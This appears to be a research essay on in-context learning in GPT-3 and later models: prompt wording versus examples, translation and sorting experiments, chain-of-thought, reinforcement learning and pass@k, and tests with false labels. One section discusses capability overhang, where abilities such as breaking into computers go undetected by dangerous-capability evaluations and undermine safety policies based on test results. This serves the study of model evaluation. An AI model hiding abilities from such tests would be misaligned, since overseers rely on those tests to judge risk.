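With the newer figures, a later version of her model puts AGI in 2030. Alexander's explanation of her error doesn't involve learning from examples. He also says that in 2024 developers began having models do much more computation while answering a question. That change, along with the fine-tuning developers used to make models follow instructions, makes it hard to say how much of the later progress came from size alone. The commenter who gave a chance of over 60 percent had also predicted that a model 10 to 100 times larger than GPT-3 would use calculus much as people do. Later models can do calculus, but developers had changed much more about them than their size.

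Nostalgebraist's forecasts have held up less well than the criticisms in the original post. The post predicted that people would always prefer fine-tuning to prompts. This was wrong for most users, who now type requests into a chatbot, though the companies that make chatbots do fine-tune them first. In a later post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist predicted that larger models won't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and that little will come of their abstract reasoning. GPT-4's success on long sums that GPT-3 nearly always got wrong counts against this. Nostalgebraist has dropped a few points from the 2020 post but stands by most of it, including the complaint that the few-shot results were "philosophically confusing and numerically unimpressive".

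## Translation and sorting prompts that work without examples

In 2020, task location, the idea that the examples in GPT-3's prompts only identify the task, was mostly a guess. Reynolds and McDonell tested it the following year. If the idea is right, other text that identifies the task equally well should produce equally good answers. If GPT-3 instead learns the task from the examples, removing them should make its answers worse.

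They tried this with translation from French to English, and argued from the results that GPT-3 is "often not actually learning the task during run time". Their first prompt, which they called the "simple colon", contains only the names of the two languages:

```
French: [French sentence]
English:
```

Their second, the "master translator", sets a small scene:

```
A French phrase is provided: [French sentence]
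The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:
```

Reynolds and McDonell thought a prompt had to make every continuation except the right one unlikely. Both prompts work this way, without explaining how to translate. GPT-3 trained on text by a huge number of people, so it gives some probability to anything that any of them might write next. After "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, it might write another French sentence, which they describe as the most common failure. The label "English:" makes that much less likely. Describing the translator as flawless should also make a clumsy translation less likely, because it wouldn't fit the story.

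### How BLEU scores a translation

Reynolds and McDonell measured the results with BLEU, a standard score for machine translation. A program compares the model's translation with one by a person and counts how many runs of one, two, three and four words they share. The score is

$$\text{BLEU}=100\times B\times(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the model's *n*-word runs that also appear in the human translation. *B* is 1 unless the model's translation is too short, in which case it lowers the score.

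If the human translation is "she left the house early this morning" and the model writes "she left her house early this morning", six of the model's seven words match, along with four of its six word pairs, two of its five three-word sequences and one of its four four-word sequences. The score is 49 out of 100, although a reader might think the two sentences equally good. Researchers normally add up the counts over a whole test set, but even good translations still score far below 100. A difference of two or three points may come from word choice alone. A model that continues the French text instead of translating it scores almost zero on that sentence, even if it could have translated it well.

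### Scores with and without examples

Reynolds and McDonell used Babbage and Curie, two of the models that OpenAI offered to paying users. OpenAI hadn't published their sizes, so Reynolds and McDonell assumed that they were the 6.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models from the GPT-3 paper. The first three rows are the scores OpenAI had published for models of those sizes, and the others come from the new tests:

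| Prompt | Babbage, or OpenAI's 6.7 billion | Curie, or OpenAI's 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published score, no examples | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's published score, one example | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI's published score, 64 examples | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format repeated, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format repeated, one example | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format repeated, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
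| Simple colon, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples scored 33.3, compared with 27.9 for OpenAI's format with ten examples. On Babbage, the colon prompt scored slightly lower than the ten-example format, 23.5 to 25.1, but the master translator prompt beat both.

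The prompts without examples compare less well with OpenAI's published scores. OpenAI had reported 38.3 for its 13-billion-parameter model with 64 examples, five points above the colon prompt on Curie. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't repeat the 64-example test because of limits on the service, and their one-example scores were 7 to 10 points lower than OpenAI's. They suggest that OpenAI had changed the service since its paper or had used settings it didn't report. Whatever the reason, their prompts without examples beat a rather weak version of few-shot prompting.

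Results from the colon prompt alone are better evidence for their argument, because that prompt's wording stays the same as examples are added. Once the layout had made the task clear, adding ten solved translations raised Curie's score only from 33.3 to 33.4 and Babbage's from 23.5 to 24.1.

The assumed model sizes were probably wrong. *gpt3 model sizes*, by the open language model group EleutherAI, compares the service's models with OpenAI's published scores on four tests. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, Babbage got 62.4 percent, close to the 63.6 percent OpenAI reported for its 1.3-billion-parameter model and well below the 70.3 percent for its 6.7-billion-parameter model. Curie's scores were closest to those of the 6.7-billion-parameter model. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, a user quotes a list from OpenAI that gives similar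 sizes, 6.7 billion for Curie and 1 billion for Babbage.

This correction strengthens Reynolds and McDonell's case. If Curie had 6.7 billion parameters, its score of 33.3 without examples should be compared with the first column of OpenAI's scores, where it is above the 31.6 published for one example and only about three points below the score for 64. The 64 examples may have added those three points without teaching the model any French. They came from the same collection as the test sentences and could have shown the model what kind of English the human translators wrote, and matching that style would raise its BLEU score.

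The table leaves out the largest GPT-3 model, the one people were arguing about. OpenAI had reported BLEU scores for that model on French to English of 21.2 with no examples, 33.7 with one and 39.2 with 64. With only a better prompt, the far smaller Curie scored about 12 points above that 21.2. The two sets of scores use slightly different versions of BLEU, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. So the 21.2 is a poor measure of how well the largest model could translate, and much of its apparent gain from examples may have come from replacing a bad prompt.

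OpenAI's scores for other languages give mixed support to the idea that examples help by showing the model which task to do. One example raised the largest model's Romanian-to-English score from 19.9 to 38.6, and 63 more added less than a point. Nobody could learn Romanian from one sentence, so that example must have identified the task. For German to English, though, the first example added about 3 points and the other 63 added 10. One German sentence identifies the task as clearly as one Romanian sentence does, so identifying the task doesn't explain why so much of the improvement came later.

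### Why one example made translations worse

When Reynolds and McDonell added a single example to the colon prompt, its scores fell by 5 to 6 points on both models. The scores recovered when they added ten. They read the translations and found that GPT-3 had often treated the example as the start of a text that the next sentence should continue, rather than as a separate sample of the same task. They call this "semantic contamination".

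An invented case makes the problem easier to see:

```
French: La boulangerie était fermée.
English: The bakery was closed.

French: Il est rentré les mains vides.
English:
```

The second French sentence means "He came home empty-handed." After reading about the bakery, a model might translate it as "He came home without any bread", which fits the story but is a bad translation. Ten unrelated sentences would make it obvious that they don't form a story.

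Fine-tuning treats the examples as separate cases, but a language model processes a prompt as one continuous text, so an example's subject can affect the answer as much as its form does. This can be harmful, but Reynolds and McDonell mention other researchers who improved GPT-3's scores by choosing examples to suit each question.

The fall in scores shows that GPT-3 wasn't using the prompt as a small training set for translation. It may still have learned something from the example, since people also draw wrong conclusions from a single case. OpenAI had seen something similar on LAMBADA, where a single example lowered the largest model's score by almost 4 points, although the version without examples used a different format. OpenAI's explanation was that models may need several examples to recognize the pattern.

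### Sorting a list with and without Python

Sorting a list of numbers is a better test than translation in one way, because someone who didn't know the task could work out the rule from a few solved lists. In a comment on *larger language models may disappoint you*, a pseudonymous writer called janus, who had also argued for task location on a blog, reported how often GPT-3 correctly sorted five whole numbers:

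| Prompt | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Description of the task in ordinary English, no examples | 28% |
| Ten solved examples | 50% |
| Text in the style of Python code and its documentation, no examples | 76% |

There are 120 ways to arrange five different numbers, so a model guessing at random would be right less than 1 percent of the time. Even the worst prompt did better than that, so it brought out some ability to sort.

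janus didn't include the Python prompt in the comment, but other people wrote similar ones. Aivean (2021), in *Evaluate Codex accuracy on random list sorting task*, wrote one for Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. It begins with a few sentences about Python's sort function, including the fact that the smallest number comes first, and ends like this, with random numbers in the brackets:

```
For example:
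list = [62, 8, 91, 35, 17]
list.sort() =>
```

GPT-3 did much worse at sorting with ten examples than with the Python prompt, which contained none. This is not what we would expect if the examples had taught it to sort. As janus pointed out, the Python prompt adds no information about how to sort a list, so the ability that produced the 76 percent score was already in the weights. The examples brought out only part of that ability. A user who had tried only the first two prompts would have underestimated the model, which makes this a case of capability overhang.

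janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned a "deep pattern" for sorting such lists but often failed to access it. nostalgebraist doubted that the model had anything like a sorting procedure. Programming tutorials often print a short list before and after sorting, and the model could have stored a great many of these in compressed form. Blending them would usually put a few small numbers in order, with some help from a general sense of which numbers are bigger, but it wouldn't work for lists of any length. nostalgebraist's evidence was the unreliability itself. GPT-3 gets English grammar right in almost any context, while its sorting depended on whether the prompt looked like a tutorial.

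These explanations disagree about how general the skill was, but in both of them GPT-3 acquired it in pretraining.

The sorting result comes from a forum comment that gives only three percentages and no sample size. Another forum user later repeated the test on davinci-002, a newer OpenAI model, which sorted five numbers easily with any of the prompts. With ten numbers, it was right about 60 percent of the time after either a plain instruction or a Python-style prompt, and about 25 percent after 32 solved examples. The Python-style prompt no longer had an advantage, so that advantage may have been specific to the original GPT-3. But the prompt with examples again did worse than a prompt without any, which is hard to explain if the examples were teaching the model to sort. On Mixtral, an open model, the same user found no clear difference between the three kinds of prompt.

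### Tasks that no prompt can name

Translation was an easy case for Reynolds and McDonell to choose because OpenAI had already written that GPT-3 must have learned to translate in pretraining. Their experiment confirmed this and measured how little the examples contributed once the prompt was clear. It also suggested that OpenAI's zero-shot scores could be far too low. Reynolds and McDonell say that simple format changes also improved most of OpenAI's other worst zero-shot prompts, especially for question answering, but they worked through only translation in detail.

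The method works only for tasks that a prompt can name. The words "French" and "English" are enough to identify translation because the web is full of translated text with those labels. No familiar phrase identifies the rule that "foo" means a review mentions a person and "bar" means it doesn't. A researcher could describe the rule in the prompt instead of giving examples, but the model would still be getting the rule from the prompt, so following it correctly wouldn't be evidence that the model had learned the task in pretraining.

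Naming a task isn't always enough. GPT-J got almost no additions right until the prompt included examples, even though the word "plus" named the operation. Reynolds and McDonell still recommend examples when a task needs an unusual format or is easier to show than to describe.

janus made a larger concession in the same comment, writing that GPT-3 is capable of meta-learning and that the idea is "often misleading, especially for some tasks like translation". To continue a long story sensibly, a model has to use what the story has established about its characters, and janus saw few-shot prompts as a special case of this. A character's personality can be new to the model, so the prompt must supply it. But using such details is something the model could have practised on every novel in its training text, which makes this closer to the invented-word tests than to learning a new skill.

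### Later comparisons of instructions and examples

Researchers have also tested what examples contribute by damaging them. *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs* (2023) took good translation examples and altered either the original sentences or their translations. Altering the originals had little effect, while altering the translations could make the model's output drastically worse. The model seems to have relied mainly on the translations, which show what the output should look like, whereas learning which foreign words correspond to which English ones would have required both sides of each pair. This result fits task location, but it also means that bad examples can make a model's output much worse even when it already has the skill.

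The order of examples makes it harder to compare few-shot prompts with instructions. By 2021, researchers had found that rearranging the same examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. A later study found the same sensitivity in models of every size it tested, and a good order for one model didn't carry over to another. More recent work, on tests that include mathematics problems, suggests that order deserves as much attention as the choice of examples. A single few-shot score therefore depends partly on luck. Reynolds and McDonell compared carefully worded instructions with examples in a standard format, and might have found a smaller difference if they had chosen and ordered the examples with the same care.

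Choosing an instruction can also involve examples indirectly. Someone who tries 20 wordings on questions with known answers and keeps the best one has used those answers to choose the prompt, even though none of them appears in it.

Developers have since made plain instructions work much better. janus noted in 2021 that OpenAI's "instruct" models, which had further training to follow requests, usually followed one-line instructions, while the original models often reacted to them "chaotically". One recent benchmark tests language models on sorting with only a short instruction, because its designers think such a basic skill shouldn't depend on examples or careful wording. But good results from fine-tuned models are weaker evidence about pretraining than Curie's results, because these models may have been trained on the task after pretraining or become better at recognizing what the user wants.

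## Abilities that only some prompts reveal

Task location makes GPT-3 look less impressive, because it means the model learns little from the examples in a prompt. It also makes the model harder to test. If a prompt only brings out an ability that is already in the weights, a low score may mean that the tester wrote a poor prompt, so the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Reynolds and McDonell's translation prompts had shown how far a score can fall below the model's real ability. This worries people who work on AI safety, because when they test a model for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, they want to know the most it can do.

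Early users noticed the problem within weeks of getting access. Sabeti's *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post about writing fiction with the model, warns that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". Gwern turned this into a rule, which a user quoted in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter discussion: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling here means having the model write an answer. A wrong answer can come from the prompt or from settings such as how randomly the program picks each token. Gwern added that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, he nearly always found a prompt and settings that worked.

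### A failure that a new prompt reversed

Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, questioned GPT-3 for *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. It answered that a giraffe has two eyes, but also that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, so it seemed unable to recognize nonsense. But Lacker pointed out that he had used OpenAI's standard prompt for questions and answers, which contains five sensible questions with sensible answers, so nothing in it suggested that GPT-3 could reject a question.

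Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, then wrote a different prompt. It described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two nonsense questions as examples. With this prompt, GPT-3 rejected questions it had answered for Lacker. Cammarata said he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Sabeti tested the idea further in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, using more examples. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Most of its mistakes were on questions nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Caesar.

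The score of 29 is slightly generous because it includes a question GPT-3 at first rejected, "How does a computer hard drive work?" Sabeti noticed that both examples in the prompt beginning with "How" were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones, asked again and counted the new answer. He also rewrote some of the nonsense examples as sensible questions with similar wording, and GPT-3 rejected six of the eight he tried, including "Where do people learn to play piano?" The prompt had apparently led GPT-3 to associate certain words with nonsense.

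Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) gave it a third option, "I don't know", and asked questions that were odd but meaningful. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand, and "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance on a very small sample but was "certainly not reliable".

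So Lacker's test had underestimated GPT-3, which could tell most nonsense questions from most sensible ones when the prompt gave it a way to. But a successful prompt shows only that a model has some ability that produces the right answers. Davis's questions suggest that GPT-3's ability was narrower than understanding which questions make sense.

### Capability overhang and spare hardware

A capability overhang, or ability that users haven't yet drawn out of a model, can suddenly become a risk. Suppose a company uses a model to sort its email for a year, and then someone discovers a prompt that makes the same model find security holes in software. The risk from the model has grown even though the model hasn't changed, and anyone who reads the prompt online can use it the same day.

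Forecasters also use "overhang" for a surplus of computing power. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software, so that the first such system could quickly be followed by many more. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses a similar term for new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. In both cases, someone still has to develop the software or algorithm, whereas in a capability overhang the trained model already exists and its users lack only a good way to use it.

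*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a LessWrong post that prompted a discussion of GPT-5, argues that models' untapped abilities, or "overhang", undermine safety policies based on test results. If a company promises to stop when a model crosses a certain line in testing, the model may have crossed that line long before the tests show it. The post attributes the overhang to competition, which pushes companies to move on to the next model before they have studied the current one. It adds that safety researchers can measure the overhang only by finding better ways to use models, which also makes AI more capable.

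### Why written steps help

Some prompts extend GPT-3's abilities by letting it do more computation before it answers. GPT-3 computes each token in one pass through 96 layers. If the first token of its reply has to be the answer, the whole calculation must fit into one pass. Writing intermediate steps first gives it another pass for each token, and later passes can use the earlier steps. Reynolds and McDonell compare this to giving a person scratch paper. They suspect that the lack of intermediate steps was one reason GPT-3 scored barely above chance on some parts of a large multiple-choice test.

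Parity is a simple example. The task is to tell whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. In *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task*, a LessWrong discussion, a user reported that GPT-3 usually just copied the previous line of the prompt. It gave the two possible answers about equal probability, so there was no sign that the examples had helped. The user suggested writing out the procedure. For the string 1101, it might look like this:

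```
1: odd
1: even
0: even
1: odd
```

Each line depends only on the line before it and one new digit. If $s_t$ is 1 when the count so far is odd and 0 when it is even, and $x_t$ is the next digit, the rule is

$$s_t=(s_{t-1}+x_t)\bmod 2$$

A model that can do this single step can in principle handle a string of any length that fits in its prompt, but errors add up. If it gets each step right 98 percent of the time, it will process 50 digits without an error only about 36 percent of the time.

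Step-by-step prompting complicates the choice between task location and task learning. The model may have learned each step in pretraining but might be unable to give the final answer in one pass with any prompt. Writing out the steps lets it combine familiar operations into a longer calculation, so it can produce a new result without learning a new operation.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell tried to get GPT-3 to write steps by adding "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" after a question. In one question, *f*(*x*) was *x* times *x* and the task was to find *f*(*f*(3)), which is 81. GPT-3 first wrote 27. It then correctly calculated that *f*(3) is 9, but repeated 27 as the final answer. Elsewhere in their paper, Reynolds and McDonell warn of a similar problem: once a model has written an answer, the reasoning that follows may only justify it,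 so the prompt should delay the answer until the reasoning is finished.

Wei and colleagues put written reasoning into the solved examples themselves in 2022, a method now known as chain-of-thought prompting. An ordinary example shows a question followed by its answer. A chain-of-thought example also shows how to get there:

```
A box holds 3 pens. Ana adds 4 and takes out 2. How many are left?
3 + 4 = 7. 7 - 2 = 5. The answer is 5.
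```

When the examples in a prompt include worked steps, the model tends to write steps for the next question too. These examples are harder to classify than sentence pairs in a translation prompt, because they demonstrate a method as well as identifying the task, and the model could be learning the method from them.

Kojima and colleagues ruled out that possibility the same year by giving the model no examples, only the sentence "Let's think step by step". The sentence doesn't explain how to solve anything. If it improves a model's answers, the model must have learned in pretraining how to break problems into steps, an ability the earlier prompts hadn't brought out. This makes it a purer test of capability overhang than a prompt with worked solutions.

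Written steps don't always help. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* reports that GPT-3 didn't seem to benefit from examples that worked through additions digit by digit, possibly because this method didn't match GPT-3's tokens, which often hold several digits. GPT-3 also failed when the researchers put separators between the digits in an ordinary few-shot prompt, although the sums were the same. A person would find this change trivial, so the model's skill at addition was probably tied to a familiar format.

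### Lucky prompts and prompts that give the answer away

The claim that a better prompt would reveal an ability can be abused. A researcher who tries many prompts will sometimes find one that does well by luck. Suppose a test has 20 yes-or-no questions and a model can only guess. It has about a 2.07 percent chance of getting at least 15 right. If a researcher tries 100 prompts and each produces a fresh set of guesses, the chance that at least one of them gets 15 or more is

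$$1-(1-0.0207)^{100}\approx 0.88$$

The researcher could then report 75 percent accuracy from a model that answers at random. Testing the winning prompt on held-out questions, which were not used to select it, would reveal the mistake, because the prompt would score about 50 percent on them. A longer test also helps. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best of 1,000 prompts would typically score only about 55 percent by chance, so a score of 80 percent would need another explanation.

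A prompt can also supply part of the solution. Reynolds and McDonell mention early demonstrations in which GPT-3 solved mathematics problems while a person guided it through the steps. Someone who knows the answer can give information away by asking the model to check its work only when it is wrong, even if every message sounds neutral. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that writing detailed instructions for a single task takes human effort and intelligence, so the model deserves less of the credit. Using one fixed prompt for every question, such as "Let's think step by step", avoids most of this because the same words can't contain the answers to a thousand different problems.

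### When failures count as evidence

The more serious danger is that nobody can prove the claim wrong. However many prompts fail, a believer can say that the right one hasn't been found yet. In one sense, a prompt that works always exists, since someone could write the answer in the prompt and ask GPT-3 to copy it.

Putting a limit on the search makes the claim testable. If *B* is a budget, such as 50 prompts or a week of work, and $\mathcal{P}_B$ is the set of prompts a tester can try within it, then the model's measured ability is

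$$A(B)=\max_{p\in \mathcal{P}_B}\text{score}(p)$$

The tester finds the best prompt using one set of questions and reports its score on a held-out set. If two people disagree about whether another week of searching for a better prompt would help, they can find out by searching for another week.

Failures within such a budget are evidence of absence, even if they aren't proof. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it, and that a week's search would find a working prompt 80 percent of the time if the ability were there. If the search fails, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50 percent to

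$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times1}\approx 17\%$$

Gwern's rule is therefore right that failed prompts can't prove a model lacks an ability, but they can still justify concluding that it probably does. The strength of that evidence depends on how well someone searched for a prompt that works. Lacker tried only one prompt for nonsense questions, so its failure is weak evidence.

The model's probabilities give more information than its answers. When asked how many bonks are in a quoit under Cammarata's prompt, GPT-3 gave a 36 percent probability to the first token of "yo be real", the reply that rejects the question, and 17.5 percent to the first token of an ordinary answer. When Sabeti chose the ordinary answer by hand, GPT-3 went on to claim that a quoit has two bonks. A tester who saw only that sentence would have missed the model's preference for rejecting the question. On parity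 questions, GPT-3 had no such preference for the right answer, which makes a hidden ability to answer in one pass less likely.

In another 2020 case, GPT-3 wrote both sides of a conversation in which a student called John kept failing to learn to tell whether brackets were balanced. By one reader's count, John was right 18 times out of 32, about what guessing would give. One suggested explanation was that GPT-3 might be able to apply the rule but predict that John wouldn't learn it. If so, a more expert character should do better. Someone tested this with mathematicians, calculators and a Python program in AI Dungeon, a game built on GPT-3, but none worked reliably. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the game's makers had trained its model further on adventure stories.

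Reynolds and McDonell propose a more general check, which is to score the questions a model attempted separately from those it didn't. With OpenAI's translation prompt, GPT-3 sometimes wrote blanks or underscores, as if leaving space for a student's answer. On a test with right and wrong answers, if *a* is the share of questions the model attempts and *q* is its accuracy on those,

$$\text{score}=a\times q$$

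A model that attempts a task 40 percent of the time and succeeds in 80 percent of those attempts scores 32 percent. If a clearer prompt makes it attempt the task 95 percent of the time, its score rises to 76 percent, even though its attempts succeed no more often. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that GPT-3's translation scores with no examples and with 64 examples would become similar if researchers left out the cases in which it hadn't tried to translate. If the scores stayed far apart, that would suggest that the examples improved the translations themselves.

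### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Developers now rely less on clever prompts and more on further training to bring out reasoning. In reinforcement learning for mathematics or programming, a model writes many solutions to problems with checkable answers, and training makes the kinds of text that led to correct answers more probable. Since this method can only reward solutions the model has written, it might just make the model use abilities from pretraining more often. But the model changes as it trains, so it may start writing solutions it could not have found at the beginning.

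Researchers try to separate these possibilities by giving the pretrained model many attempts at each problem. If its chance of success on one attempt is *p*, its chance of solving the problem at least once in *k* independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A pretrained model that solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises its single-attempt success rate to 60 percent, the gain is very useful, but the model could already produce a solution before that training.

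The pretrained model can even overtake the trained one. Take a test with two problems:

| Model | First problem, one attempt | Second problem, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In this invented example, training made the model much more reliable on one problem but removed the approach that sometimes solved the other. Researchers who think reinforcement learning mainly elicits existing ability look for results like this, while those who think it adds ability look for problems that the trained model solves and the pretrained model misses no matter how many times it tries. Results published in 2025 and 2026 have supported both sides.

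Part of the disagreement may come from the length of the problems. Suppose training raises a model's chance of getting each step of a solution right from 50 to 90 percent. On a ten-step problem, the pretrained model succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so 1,000 attempts will usually include a correct solution, and training seems to have only elicited an existing ability. On a 20-step problem, the pretrained model succeeds about once in a million attempts, so 1,000 attempts will almost certainly all fail. The trained model succeeds 12 percent of the time, so the same improvement looks like a new ability. Random guessing can also produce correct answers. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, guessing finds it in 1,000 attempts about 63 percent of the time, so researchers also need to read the reasoning.

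When a small amount of further training greatly improves a model's performance, the model probably had most of the ability already. That is harder to argue when the amount of training is large. One commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* says that xAI used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. Training on that scale could teach a model a great deal, even if some of the effect comes from eliciting abilities it already had.

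### What better elicitation is worth

One way to measure the benefit of a better prompt is to estimate how much extra training computation would produce the same improvement. OpenAI's arithmetic scores allow a rough estimate because all eight GPT-3 models trained on the same number of tokens, so training computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model did almost as well with one example as the largest model did with none, so the example helped nearly as much as 13 times the training computation. On three-digit addition, though, the smaller model with 50 examples was still far behind the largest model with none. Better prompting could replace more training only when the smaller model already had most of the skill.

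For recent models the estimates are mostly informal. A commenter on the overhang post thinks the gap between what models can do and what users get from them has shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning has brought out the abilities that were easiest to reach. They guess that spending vast amounts of computation on each answer could give users the abilities of models 6 to 12 months in the future, at a much higher cost. When forecasters checked Cotra's predictions against later data, they found that effective training computation grew 10.7 times a year. If that rate holds, a lead of 6 to 12 months is equivalent to using about 3 to 11 times as much effective training computation.

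Better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, may add less. Another commenter says Claude 4 Opus solved 67 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, with little more than access to a command line, and 74 percent with a more elaborate setup. The commenter also thinks METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, gained less from its extensive work on scaffolding than it would have by waiting six months for developers to improve the models' training.

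Developers may elicit programming skill unusually well because companies earn money from it. Claude made many mistakes when Anthropic had it run a small shop, and Anthropic thought better tools and instructions could fix many of them. One proposal is to estimate a model's hidden ability cautiously by assuming it could do as well on such messy tasks as on the tasks developers train it for most heavily. Nobody knows exactly how well skill on one kind of task carries over to another, so the estimate could still be wrong.

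A skeptic in the same discussion suggests testing this more directly by checking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people used everything they have since learned about drawing out abilities. If an old model could do so with its weights unchanged, it already had those abilities when its developers first tested it. Otherwise, the later models must have gained something from their training that better prompts could not have drawn out of the old one.

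## Examples with false labels

A better prompt can show that a model had an ability before it saw any examples. To find out what the examples contribute, researchers have given models examples with wrong answers. If a model learns a task from its examples, wrong answers should lower its accuracy. If the examples only help it recognize a task it learned in pretraining, wrong answers should have little effect, because the examples still show what kind of text to expect and which answers are allowed.

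The table shows an invented prompt with four labelled film reviews and a fifth, "A joy from start to finish", for the model to label. Each column has a different set of labels, and the last two rows give the answer that each explanation predicts.

| | Correct | Random | Flipped | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm and funny film" | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| "Two hours of tedium" | negative | positive | positive | bar |
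| "The cast is superb" | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| "I walked out early" | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| Prediction of task location | positive | positive | positive | a guess |
| Prediction of task learning | positive | a guess | negative | foo |

Random labels are a weaker test than they seem. With two possible labels, about half of them are right by chance, and a good learner that already knew about film reviews might dismiss the rest as mistakes. Flipped labels are all false but follow a consistent rule, so a model that learns from them should score below 50 percent when researchers mark its answers against the true labels. If a model's accuracy with correct labels is *a*, and it follows the flipped labels on a share *f* of the questions, its accuracy becomes

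$$\text{accuracy}=(1-f)\,a+f\,(1-a)$$

A model that is right 80 percent of the time and always follows the flipped labels scores 20 percent.

### Random labels in 26 datasets

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested random labels on six models, ranging from 774 million parameters to the largest GPT-3. They used 16 text-classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

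Prompts could help even when all their examples had wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J kept 97 percent of the improvement it got from correct examples. On classification tasks, its score fell by nearly 10 percent but was still higher than with no examples.

Other changes lowered scores more. When the researchers replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, scores usually fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method, in which the model reads a text and gives a probability to each label. When the prompt contained only texts or only labels, the model scored about the same as with no examples. Most of the examples' benefit therefore came from showing the model the kind of text, the possible labels and the layout.

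One of the six models, MetaICL, had received extra training in using examples from a prompt, yet random labels lowered its score by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suspect that this training taught it to rely on the layout and the set of labels, which are easier to pick up than the link between a text and its label.

Min et al. concluded that, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels from the examples, their findings suggest that models "do not learn new tasks at test time". They allowed that adapting to a format or a kind of text could also count as learning. Much like Reynolds and McDonell, they explained the scores by what the model had already learned in pretraining, such as associating a good review with the word "positive". They warned that examples might not work for a task whose rule the model hadn't already learned.

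### How much the result depends on the test

Random labels lowered scores by a few points on average, but the losses varied widely. On a set of financial news sentences, GPT-J lost almost 14 points. Min and colleagues also acknowledge a reply from the same year, *Ground-truth labels matter*, by Junyeob Kim, Kang Min Yoo and others, which found that flipped labels substantially lowered scores on classification tasks. It also reported large differences between tasks and models. The reply estimated the effect of random labels partly from the scores with flipped ones, while Min and colleagues drew random labels directly, so the two groups weren't measuring quite the same thing.

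Under the usual scoring method, three of the models did no better than guessing on many of the classification tasks even with correct labels, so random labels had little room to lower their scores. If a model scores 53 percent on a two-label task, where guessing scores 50 percent, random labels can be expected to lower its score by at most 3 points.

The multiple-choice questions are also a poor test of learning because knowing which metal conducts electricity doesn't help a model work out which animal lays eggs. Even an excellent learner would gain little from correct answers in the examples and lose little from wrong ones. Because of the cost, Min and colleagues tested GPT-3 on only six datasets, three of them multiple choice, so their evidence for task location is much stronger for small models than for GPT-3.

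### Flipped labels in larger models

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested models from OpenAI and Google with flipped labels. Each prompt contained 16 examples of each label, twice as many as Min and colleagues had used for a two-label task. The tests included film reviews, hate speech and pairs of questions that might mean the same thing. The clearest result came from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model with further training to follow instructions. Its average accuracy fell from 90.3 percent with correct labels to 22.5 percent with flipped ones. By the formula above, following the false labels on about 84 percent of the questions would produce this drop.

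Smaller models mostly kept giving the usual answers. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override knowledge from pretraining emerges with size.

The original GPT-3 doesn't fit this conclusion well. With every label flipped, the accuracy of its largest version, davinci, fell only to about the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues therefore counted davinci as a "small" model, although it has 175 billion parameters. Defining size by behaviour makes the conclusion partly circular. OpenAI also hadn't published the sizes of its later models, so text-davinci-002 may have followed flipped labels because of its training rather than its size.

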